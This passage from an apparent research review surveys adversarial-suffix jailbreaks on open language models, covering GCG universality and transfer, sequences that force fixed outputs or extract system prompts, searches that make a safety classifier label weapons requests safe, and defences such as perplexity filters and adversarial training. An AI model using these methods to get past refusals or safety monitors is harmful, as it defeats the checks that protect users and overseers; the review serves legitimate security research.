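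In the upper half of the model, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of added text the team tested, including random words, formatting instructions and a jailbreak written by hand. The harmful request's share fell to almost nothing. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen.

More dominant suffixes also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between average dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The correlation was weak in the first and last layers. It held when dominance was measured only on attempts that the model refused, so it is not simply a by-product of success. Still, it leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained. Dominance also measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so a highly dominant suffix could displace the request's contribution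 without adding anything useful.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that dominance matters. During each run, the team ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention score and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The method needs no retraining and no knowledge of where a suffix begins. The table shows its effect on 1,500 attack prompts and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

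| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half in every model. MMLU scores fell by about one point or less, and scores on a test of open-ended answers fell by up to 2.2 points. The attack prompts came from searches against the unprotected models, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against a search that accounted for it.

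### Interference between features

None of this explains why unrelated tokens should have such effects in the first place. One proposal starts from *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more features than its states have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each feature registers slightly when others are active. If feature i has strength aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

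vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼᵀvᵢ)

*Interference* is the sum of what other active features contribute to a reading because their directions overlap with the one being measured. It stays small in ordinary text because few features are active at once. An optimised sequence could activate an unusual combination of features whose small overlaps all shift the reading in the same direction. For example, twenty features unrelated to bridges, each with strength 10 and an overlap of 0.05 with the bridge direction, would together raise the bridge reading by 10.

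*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave early evidence for the idea. As superposition formed in its small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that a model can learn thresholds that filter out small false readings, but the thresholds work only while the total interference stays within bounds.

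Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in small networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used the feature directions to calculate which changes to the input should be most damaging. These had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the changes found by a standard attack. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles to each other, all 1,000 attacks failed. Attacks also transferred more often between networks that had learned similar arrangements of features, with rates ranging from 5% for the least similar arrangements to 98% for the most similar.

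They then tested image classifiers after narrowing the layer before the output to force more overlap. On one ten-class image dataset, the correlation between the predicted and observed side effects of an attack was 0.89 with two dimensions in that layer and 0.16 with ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not conclude that it is necessary. They conjecture that the account also applies to much larger models, but they did not test any language models.

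The findings on text fit this explanation unevenly. It would account for twins that depend on their seemingly meaningless tokens, if many tokens each add a small push. It would also fit the one-token edits by Li and colleagues, which changed SAE latents while separate classifiers still recognised the text's subject. But fillers that can be replaced by any of hundreds of other tokens are hard to reconcile with a finely balanced combination. A simpler explanation for the surviving keywords is that the model has learned to cope with typing errors and broken sentences, and may be reading the sequence as a very badly written sentence.

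Transfer between models is consistent with both accounts, since either similar feature arrangements or similar skill at reading garbled text would allow it. The Pythia results fit poorly with a simple version of the interference account, because shared training data alone does not explain why twins transfer better from large models to small ones than from small to large.

For harmful requests, the clearest mechanism so far is that the suffix draws attention away from the request. Interference could explain how it does this, because each attention head works in a small space where features may overlap heavily. Testing this would require measuring the overlaps in a language model and checking whether they predict which tokens a search selects, which none of these studies did.

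## Tests of one sequence on many prompts and other models

An optimised sequence may fail on other prompts or other models. *Universality* means that one sequence works across many prompts on the same model, and *transfer* means that a sequence found on one model also works on another. A general-purpose trigger for a particular open model needs only universality, because anyone with the weights can run the search on that model. Transfer matters to an attacker who cannot get the target's weights or who wants one sequence for many models.

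The reader's bet allows each model to have its own sequence, so poor transfer between models would not refute it. Whether one sequence works on many prompts matters more, because the reader imagined sequences that would work when added to a prompt without being tailored to it.

### The early claims

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues averaged the loss over a batch of texts to find a single sequence that would work on many of them. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the experiment on DistilBERT, a small model that sorted reviews into positive and negative. It reports that adding five tokens cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and adding ten cut it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and 1.6% with ten. This task is much simpler than controlling what a chat model writes, because the sequence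 only had to push every review towards the one other label.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* extended the idea to chat models in 2023. Its search started with one harmful request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far. It could also add up the losses of several models, so that one suffix had to work on all of them. The target opening for the model's reply repeated the user's request, because a suffix that only made the model say "Sure" might do so by changing the subject to something harmless.

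The paper reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude, although the search used only open models. These rates cover the attack prompts collectively, so they do not show how often any single suffix worked. The paper suggests that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

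### How universal a sequence can be

In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) tried to build a more ambitious kind of trigger, which would make a model write anything the attacker chose. They call a trigger "universal" if it works for any desired output and "context-independent" if it works in any surrounding prompt. The attacker writes the desired output in plain text and places one optimised sequence before it and another after it. Together, the sequences should have the same effect as telling the model to ignore its other instructions and repeat the enclosed text.

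To find such sequences, the team took ordinary instructions from public datasets and inserted the attack at a random point in the user's text. The desired outputs included wrong answers in the right format, irrelevant answers, and answers taken from unrelated conversations. Half of the examples used JSON, a format that other software can read, because an attacker who wants to control that software needs the exact output. The team searched separately on Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, so each model had its own sequence. Conference Intel's *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, a summary of the team's 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports a success rate of roughly 70% across varied prompts and outputs.

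This is close to what the reader had in mind, since an optimised trigger serves as an instruction. But the trigger itself encodes nothing malicious. It makes the model act on the attacker's message, which is still in the prompt in readable form, where a filter could look for it.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested whether one suffix could work on many texts given to Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer. Jev receives the developer's question separately from the text, and an attacker can change only the text. For each of nine public datasets, the team searched for a suffix on ten documents and tested it on others. The suffix could not include words that named the subject of the question, so that adding it would not change the correct answer.

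The nine suffixes flipped the answer from a correct and confident "yes" to "no" on 114 of 264 held-out documents, or 43%. The rate ranged from 10% on the datasets of news stories and scientific abstracts to 67% on patents. A neutral note of the same kind flipped no answers. Familiar prompt injections, such as asking the model to ignore its instructions, also flipped none in 10,240 tests on a separate set of emails.

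Liu and colleagues also tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, which used different questions. The suffixes flipped 18% of documents on average, but one, found on full scientific papers, flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets. These included the news stories and abstracts, where the suffixes found on those same datasets had done badly. The searches on those datasets had evidently missed much better suffixes.

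A search for a suffix tailored to a single document succeeded on only 58 of 180 documents, or 32%. Universal suffixes did better, but the search for them could make up to 25 times as many queries.

The search built these suffixes mainly from about 110 ordinary English words, and most kept part of a readable phrase from the starting text, so they are not very arbitrary. The wording still mattered, since no altered version the team tested flipped more than 4% of the documents. All the flips were towards "no", which is easier than producing whichever answer is wanted. Because the study used a single closed model, Jev, it provides evidence that the suffixes work across documents and questions, but not that they transfer between models.

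Universality can be much lower for chat models and harmful requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used ordinary GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 20 harmful requests on Llama 3.2 1B, and tried every suffix on all 20 requests. Only 552 of the 40,000 combinations (1.4%) worked. In their larger experiments, some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. They also found a few suffixes that worked on many requests and a few requests that many suffixes worked on.

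### Many weak suffixes

An attacker who can try many suffixes does not need a universal one. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes from the collection that Ben-Tov and colleagues made for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. The network learned their statistical patterns and could produce new suffixes in a fraction of a second. For each harmful request, the team drew 100 suffixes and counted the request as a success if any produced a harmful reply.

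By this measure, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests with Llama 2 13B and on all of them with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. It also succeeded on every request with three newer models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral Small 24B and Olmo 3.1 32B. None of these six models had contributed suffixes to the training data, so this is strong evidence that a large supply of suffixes transfers, but not that any one suffix transfers well. With a single draw per request, the attack succeeded on 5% of requests with Llama 2 13B.

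The table compares the measured results for Llama 2 13B with 1 − 0.95ᴺ, the chance that at least one of N independent draws works if each has a 5% chance of working.

| Suffixes drawn per request | Measured success | Expected from independent 5% chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are similar enough that trying many weak suffixes could account for nearly all of the success. The measured rates are lower at 50 and 100 draws, as expected if some requests are harder than others.

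Counting a request as a success if any of 100 attempts succeeds also magnifies the automated judge's mistakes. If the judge independently flagged one in a hundred harmless replies as harmful, 63% of requests would count as successes even if every reply were harmless. Such mistakes probably do not explain most of the results, because four human raters gave 20 of the flagged replies an average harmfulness score of 4.3 out of 5.

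On GPT-4o, a closed model, drawing 100 new suffixes succeeded for 45% of requests. When Rajput and Subramanyam instead drew 100 suffixes from their training collection, the success rate was 32%. The test had only 100 requests, so the advantage of the new suffixes is uncertain, but even the old ones sometimes worked on a model very different from those used in the searches.

### Transfer between open models

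Transfer looks much weaker in work on individual suffixes. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open chat models with 25 harmful requests and used Llama Guard to judge the replies. They reported how much a suffix raised the attack success rate, because some models answered harmful requests without one.

They first repeated the searches on the three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had produced the best transfer in 2023. The resulting suffixes had some effect on other models, including MPT-7B and Koala-7B. But on six models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, the average increase was close to zero for all three groups.

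The beam search BEAST and AutoDAN, which evolves readable text, also transferred poorly. This is weaker evidence, because in the team's tests both worked much less well on Vicuna-7B itself than their inventors had reported.

Meade and colleagues then searched for suffixes on the six resistant models themselves. The table shows the average increase in attack success rate, in percentage points, for three suffixes found on each model.

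| Model used in the search | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Starling α | Starling β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 50.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 29.3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Starling α | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Starling β | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |

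Most transfer figures are zero, even between models in the same family. Suffixes found on one Llama 2 model had no effect on the other. The main exception is Starling α, where suffixes from Starling β worked better than its own. Suffixes from OpenChat-3.5, which uses the same chat template, raised Starling α's success rate even more, by 54.7 points. But suffixes from Starling α had no effect on Starling β, so similarity between two models does not guarantee transfer in both directions.

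### Why the 2023 results looked stronger

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiments with the original scoring. They optimised three suffixes on Guanaco and Vicuna models, tested them on 388 new requests, and reported the best result for each model. Their figures were similar to the original ones, so the findings above do not mean that the 2023 experiments were wrong.

| Model | Used in the search? | Success in 2023 | Success when repeated |
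| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guanaco-7B | Yes | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | Yes | 95.5% | 83.2% |
| MPT-7B | No | 65.3% | 87.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | – | 0% |

Only the results for MPT-7B and Llama 2 7B test transfer, because the search had used Guanaco and Vicuna. The high rates on those two models show that the suffixes worked on new requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* did not report transfer to Llama 2 7B, where the repeated attack failed completely. Meade and colleagues attribute their different conclusion mainly to testing a wider range of models.

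Other choices also made the earlier results look stronger. The scoring used the lenient check for stock refusal phrases. The test requests overlapped, and 25 of them mentioned bombs. Reporting the best of three suffixes left out the searches that went badly. On closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

### The effect of alignment training

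The six resistant models had all undergone *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had not, and several had learned to refuse solely through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Meade and colleagues suspected that supervised fine-tuning alone taught a model to recognise harmful requests without making it robust to suffixes.

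In one test, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from its official chat version. Across five sets of harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, so it appeared almost as safe as the official model. But early in the search for adversarial suffixes, its attack success rate had already risen by at least 40 percentage points while the official model's had not changed, so learning to refuse like the official model had evidently not made the copy as robust.

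Suffixes found on fine-tuned models were also fairly universal. They worked on requests about hate speech and controversial topics that the search had not used, but less well on one of the other test sets. The requests were similar in length and style, so more varied ones might have been harder.

Preference optimisation is probably not the whole explanation. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with preference optimisation and the other with fine-tuning alone. Suffixes worked about equally well on both. The larger models also differed in their training data, and people had tested some of them extensively by trying to make them misbehave. Any of these could have contributed to the difference.

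### What predicts success on another prompt or model

Ball and colleagues examined the internals of four chat models to learn why some suffixes also work on new prompts. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, which gave 990,000 combinations. They used three quantities to predict which combinations would work.

One was how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction. Another was the *suffix push*, or how far the suffix moved the state away from refusal. If a and a′ are the states without and with the suffix, and v is the refusal direction, then

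push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

The remaining quantity was the *orthogonal shift*, the length of the part of the change that is perpendicular to v. If the refusal direction is the first coordinate and a suffix moves the state from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The table gives the coefficients from a logistic regression with all three quantities and their interactions. A positive coefficient means success becomes more likely as the quantity increases. Because the quantities are on a common scale, a larger coefficient means a stronger association.

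| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request's activation of refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success in every model except Vicuna, where the request itself mattered more. With the other quantities at their averages, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen and 3 in Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift mattered less, and it raised the odds in some models but lowered them in others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in every model.

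The results for push agree with Arditi and colleagues' measurement of one suffix, but cover far more suffixes and models. They are a little circular, because researchers choose the refusal direction for its effect on refusals. The useful finding is how much push explains compared with the other quantities. Ben-Tov and colleagues' measure of how much a suffix dominates attention also correlated with universality, and the two measures could describe parts of the same process.

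An intervention provides some evidence that push is a cause of success. When Ball and colleagues rewarded push during the search on Llama 3.2, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. Rewarding it too heavily gave worse results than ordinary GCG did, so push alone is not enough.

Transfer between models was again uneven, with suffixes from Llama 3.2 working better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Push was again a significant predictor for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the opposite direction, there were so few successes that no quantity had a significant effect.

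### One sequence for most open models

None of these studies shows a single sequence that works on most open models. In Meade and colleagues' tests on the six resistant models, suffixes found using any one model raised the average success rate by more than ten points on at most two of the six, including the model used in the search. Suffixes spread more easily among fine-tuned models, so a test that included many of those would show more transfer. Whether a sequence works on most open models therefore depends on which models one counts. All 13 models in this test date from 2023 or 2024.

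A search for a shared sequence can use several models at once, but each additional model is another condition that the sequence must satisfy. Meade and colleagues searched on the two Llama 2 chat models together, and two of the three resulting suffixes produced no harmful replies from either model. Differences between tokenizers also make joint searches harder, because the same string can become different tokens in different models. For this reason, the team could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2 in a single search.

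Internal differences between models may also be an obstacle to a shared suffix. Each model has its own activation space and its own refusal direction. If a suffix works by pushing the state away from refusal, a shared one has to do so in every model, and the same tokens won't necessarily have that effect in all of them.

Still, a shared sequence might exist. Meade and colleagues say they do not rule one out, and the searches on Jev show how easily a search can miss a much better suffix. *SALSA* is somewhat encouraging for an attacker, since 100 draws nearly always included a suffix that worked on each open model. But it counted success over the whole set of draws, so it does not show whether the same suffix worked on most of the models. A supply of weak suffixes is enough for an attacker who can make many attempts, but not for one who can plant only a single string in a document without knowing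 which model will read it.

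## Separate searches on different open models

Under the reader's bet, each open model can have its own sequence, so searching models separately tests the bet more directly than checking whether a sequence transfers between them. Nearly all published searches judge success by what the model writes, so they test the bet only as a claim about behaviour.

### Forcing a fixed output

Early work with GCG on chat models focused on refusal. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, asked what else a sequence could make a chat model do. They worked mainly on Llama 2 7B and ran a new search for each goal. In the simplest test, the goal was an arbitrary 15-digit number, and the model wrote it every time when given a sequence of 256 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly.

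Other sequences made the model end the conversation immediately, whatever text came before them. Others made it write replies averaging 6,019 tokens instead of 128. Another made it repeat its system prompt, even though the prompt told it not to, and this also worked on system prompts not used in the search. The team also tried to make five other chat models swear at the user, with success rates from 33% to 100%. These rates measure how much of the target text the model reproduced, averaged over 50 replies, so partial matches count.

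Many of the strings were less arbitrary than they looked. Those that made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund contained misspelt pieces of the promise. When the search could use only tokens without letters, its success rate on this task was about 10%. The same restriction did little harm to the system-prompt attack, which had a success rate of 80%, perhaps because repeating earlier text does not depend on any particular words. However, a string of only Chinese characters, meaningless to a Chinese reader, made the model give a chosen web address, so a sequence can sometimes produce a specific text that it shares no letters with.

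In the experiment closest to the reader's idea, Geiping and colleagues searched for tokens that would have the same effect on the output as the name "Sam Altman", without using the name's own tokens. When asked for a joke about the resulting string, Llama 2 13B produced one about Sam Altman. The researchers found such substitutes moderately hard to produce, and the substitutes matched output probabilities, not internal states.

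Two of the team's other results make a forced output weaker evidence of a malicious internal state. After swearing, models sometimes returned to their usual manner and asked the user what was going on, so the effect did not always outlast the target text. The team also tried an internal target, pushing activations past the largest value that a common 16-bit format can store, but could not reach it.

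Longer targets needed longer sequences, as Fort's rule predicts, and the required length may grow faster than the target does. Geiping and colleagues connect this with a theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which says that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model gives some probability. That prompt could be readable, so the theorem offers little support for the claim about arbitrary strings.

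### Sequences without any instruction

Most attacks on refusal keep the harmful request in the prompt and add a suffix to get the model to answer it. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, by Marco Rando and Samuel Vaiter, removes the request, so the optimised sequence is the user's entire message. The target is the opening of a harmful reply. Each search started from a row of exclamation marks and used the deliberately crude random method described earlier.

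Rando and Vaiter ran these searches for 50 target openings on each of four chat models with about seven billion parameters. Another model then scored each reply out of ten for harmfulness and for how well it fitted the target. Only full marks on both counted as a success.

| Model | Targets with a successful reply | Average number of sequences tested before success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |
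| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |

All four models had at least one such sequence, and even for Gemma the search succeeded on 26 of the 50 targets. The ranking of the models is less certain. With 50 targets per model, chance could explain the gap between Gemma and Qwen, but it is unlikely to explain Mistral's lead. The number of attempts also varied greatly from target to target.

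The judge scored replies to sequences found throughout each search, and the success rates count only the best reply from each, which may not have come from the final sequence. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), the success rate of one type of attack was 11 percentage points higher when a working prompt from any stage counted than when only the final prompt counted. According to *AmpleGCG* (2024), such gaps can arise because a suffix's loss is a poor guide to whether it works, so a search can replace a working suffix with one that has a lower loss but doesn't work.

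Counting the best reply is reasonable for the reader's bet, because one working sequence is enough wherever it turned up. But scoring so many replies magnifies the judge's mistakes, as with the 100 draws per request in *SALSA*. Rando and Vaiter also used a measure that does not depend on the judge, counting how many characters they would have to change to turn the opening of the final reply into the target. The median was near zero for all four models, so the final sequences usually forced the opening. A reply with that opening is not necessarily harmful, because a model can write an agreeable first line and then refuse.

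Taking away the instruction made the task harder. The sequences had a hundred tokens, about five times as many as a typical suffix. According to Rando and Vaiter, earlier work added a suffix to a carefully written prompt and, with a similar random search, reached 100% on the same models and requests in far fewer attempts.

The searches still had information about the task, because the target opening indicates the reply's subject. By keeping tokens that make this opening more likely, a search can collect words related to that subject, as the searches for evil twins and for the refund promise did. "Without any instruction" therefore describes how the search began, and the finished string may contain traces of the subject.

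These sequences come closer to the reader's description than a refusal suffix does. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined made a malicious request look harmless inside the model. Here nothing else in the prompt is malicious, so the sequence has to supply the subject as well as get past refusal. The sequence may make the model represent an "evil" instruction, or it may only make the opening of the reply likely, after which the model continues from its own first words. Measuring the internal states before the reply could help distinguish these possibilities, but the study covered only outputs and probabilities.

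### Are they "natural backdoors"?

Rando and Vaiter call their sequences natural backdoors, meaning triggers that arose in training without being planted. They compared the perplexity of the sequences with that of 3,000 ordinary conversations, and found that each model gave the sequences far lower probabilities than normal text of similar length. This was equally true of sequences that got the maximum score and those that didn't. They take this to mean that the sequences are rare combinations of tokens that the models learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

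Low probability is equally consistent with strings that were absent from the models' training data. There is no particular reason to expect a model to behave sensibly on such input, and a search may just find strings on which it happens to behave badly. Low probability would not rule out that someone planted the strings either, since an attacker would want a trigger that users are unlikely to type by accident.

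The search method makes the perplexity result even less informative. The search tried random replacement tokens and did not reward fluency, so it would have produced improbable strings regardless of why they worked.

Evidence from other studies fits the second explanation at least as well. The strings that Geiping and colleagues found for Llama 2 often contained *glitch tokens*, tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary that hardly ever appear in the training text. If those tokens contribute to the effect, it is because the model learned too little about them. The 15-digit number is even harder to explain as a learned response, because the model cannot have learned from its training text to answer a particular jumble of tokens with a number the researchers chose arbitrarily.

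*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents devised new search algorithms, includes a broader version of this test. Each target was a sequence of ten random tokens, and the prompt contained only the optimised sequence. If the reported losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, the best method gave each target token a typical probability of about 76% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% on Llama 3 8B. The best figures on Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B were only about 10% and 5%. So on some models, a search can come close to finding a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen random sequence.

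Training still matters to these results. The optimised sequences were longer than the targets, so a sequence could in principle contain the target and a request to repeat it. One of the agents noticed a related shortcut and started its searches from the target itself, but the researchers excluded that version from the main comparison. Models learn to copy and to follow instructions, and a search can trigger these skills with strange input. This claim is more modest than the one about natural backdoors because it doesn't require a stored link between a particular string and a particular behaviour.

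To support the stronger claim, a researcher could look for the sequences, or similar ones, in the training data. Outsiders cannot do this for these four models because the developers have not released the data. A researcher could also train several models on the same text from different random starting weights. Links that come from the data should tend to appear in all of the models, unlike accidents of one model's weights. The two Llama 2 chat models in Meade and colleagues' study, which have similar training but different sizes, shared no working suffixes. This is weak evidence against learned links, although the difference in size might also explain it.

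### Stronger searches and hardened models

*Claudini* gave AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published search methods and let them write and test better ones. The agents produced search algorithms, and each algorithm then had to find its own attack sequences on the target model.

One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. The sequences had to make it classify harmful requests as safe without reasoning about them first. They were tested on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The agents had not used any of these requests in development. The best published method succeeded 48% of the time, while the best algorithms from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%.

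This result is directly relevant to the worry that a sequence could spoil a model's judgement of its own prompt. The model's only task was to judge the prompt, and an added string reversed its verdict in most cases. But the experiment measured only the verdict, so the model might still have represented the requests as harmful.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, such as a web page. The attacker's sequence, placed in the untrusted part of the prompt, had to make the model output a single chosen word instead of following the user's harmless instruction. The strongest published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 instructions, and the best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on all 50. On the 8-billion-parameter version, two agent-designed algorithms reached 84% and 92%. The agents had developed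 these algorithms on other models, with random tokens as targets.

A perfect score on a model hardened by training is strong evidence that the training does not remove every working sequence. But forcing one word is much easier than controlling a whole reply, so the same score cannot be assumed for more demanding goals.

On random targets in Llama 2 7B, every agent-designed method in the comparison did worse than an ordinary version of GCG with tuned settings. Llama 2 was also among the models that resisted transferred suffixes in Meade and colleagues' tests. It may have fewer steering sequences, or they may only be harder to find. The *Claudini* team regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, since the agents mostly recombined known ideas.

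### What makes a sequence fail

A *perplexity filter* rejects prompts that a language model finds too improbable. It should work well against the sequences in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, because their perplexities hardly overlapped with those of ordinary conversations. The gap was larger than earlier work had found for suffixes. One likely reason is that these sequences fill the whole message, whereas a suffix can follow ordinary text that lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt. Suppose 20 tokens with an average cross-entropy of 10 follow 980 tokens of normal text with an average of 3.7. The average for the whole prompt is then 3.83, close enough to normal that the filter would accept it. A filter that checks short stretches separately would still detect the suffix.

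Rando and Vaiter found a separation between two sets of texts, but they did not run a filter or measure a detection rate. A strict filter would also reject some legitimate prompts, because real users paste in code, tables and unusual languages. Not all optimised sequences look like junk. Liu and colleagues made their suffixes for the model Jev mainly from common English words, and a fluency penalty can make other sequences more readable. A filter therefore narrows the choice of sequences without ruling them all out, and probably makes the attacker's task harder.

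Another possible defence is to change a few characters or tokens in several copies of the prompt, run the model on each, and follow the majority of the answers. This helps only if small changes break the sequence, and the evidence on that is mixed. Liu and colleagues' suffixes nearly stopped working when the wording changed, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues could usually delete at least one token from their prompts without any effect. In Rando and Vaiter's searches, the best of a few random one-token changes hardly ever made the loss much worse, and they conclude that no single token dominates. But the best of several changes understates the effect of a defender's edit, which would be an average one. Rando and Vaiter list SmoothLLM, a defence of this type, among those that future work should test.

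Ordinary software can make such edits by accident. A search works with token numbers, but most attackers have to enter text. If the search returns the tokens "com" and "pass", the text reads "compass", and the tokenizer may convert it into a single token. Geiping and colleagues usually restricted their searches to plain characters to make this less common. Rando and Vaiter assumed they could give the model token numbers directly, so some of their sequences might change when somebody pastes them into a chat window.

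*Adversarial training* changes the model instead of the prompt. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond properly. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), the defence had only to keep the word "purple" out of the model's replies. After adversarial training, the searches needed more steps, sequences of 100 to 300 tokens, and sometimes a hand-written starting text, but they still succeeded after an average of 12 hours on one graphics card. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) reports a lower attack success rate for every variant of its training method, but GCG still found meaningless strings that worked.

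The newer result on Meta-SecAlign also suggests that hardening a model makes these sequences more difficult to find, but that a better search algorithm can offset much of the added difficulty. Tests of defences do not always allow for stronger searches. The experiments in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) used classification tasks and searches of only ten rounds. A model that withstands such a short search may have many sequences that a longer one would find.

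Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal states, so it seems the most relevant defence for a bet about those states. Its effect depends on where the disturbance occurs, and *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) found that training against disturbances at the last layer did not consistently make models more robust. The Llama model given latent adversarial training resisted a fixed text cue, but steering still worked on it. This result leaves open whether a search could find a working sequence.

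### Which open models the studies cover

The four models in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* and most others studied in this literature date from 2023 and 2024. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests AI agents' resistance to injected instructions, still uses an older model, Llama 3 8B, to generate its optimised suffixes. There are results for later models, but they concern different questions.

| Model | Where the search took place | Result |
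| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | On the model itself | 4% success on harmful requests, 12% on coding requests |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | On the model itself | Up to 80% of harmful requests classified as safe |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | On the model itself | Chosen word produced in 100% of tests |
| Qwen3-235B | On Qwen3-4B | 24% to 30% success |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b come from *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which also reports success rates on harmful requests of 63% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 40% for a Llama model with one billion. The study concludes that smaller models are more vulnerable, but the three models come from three developers, so differences other than size could also explain the results. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the rates were much higher when the study checked only how each reply began. The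 low rate for gpt-oss-20b may also reflect a weak search, since the *Claudini* agents improved greatly on published methods against the related safeguard model.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested whether attacks found by searching on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also work on other models. Its figures include only attacks that had worked on the small model. About a quarter of these also worked on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so that model has working sequences too, and a direct search might find more. The same sequences succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

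A high success rate on a newer model can also be misleading. In *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), a search for suffixes reached about 90% on Qwen 2.5 3B and between 13% and 18% on Llama 3.2 3B. But Qwen's rate was already high without a suffix, and short suffixes often lowered it, so the 90% reflects how seldom Qwen refuses more than how well optimised sequences work.

Architecture may matter too. The model in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* fills in and refines a whole passage rather than writing from left to right. Suffix searches on it mostly failed, though sequences placed before the request did better.

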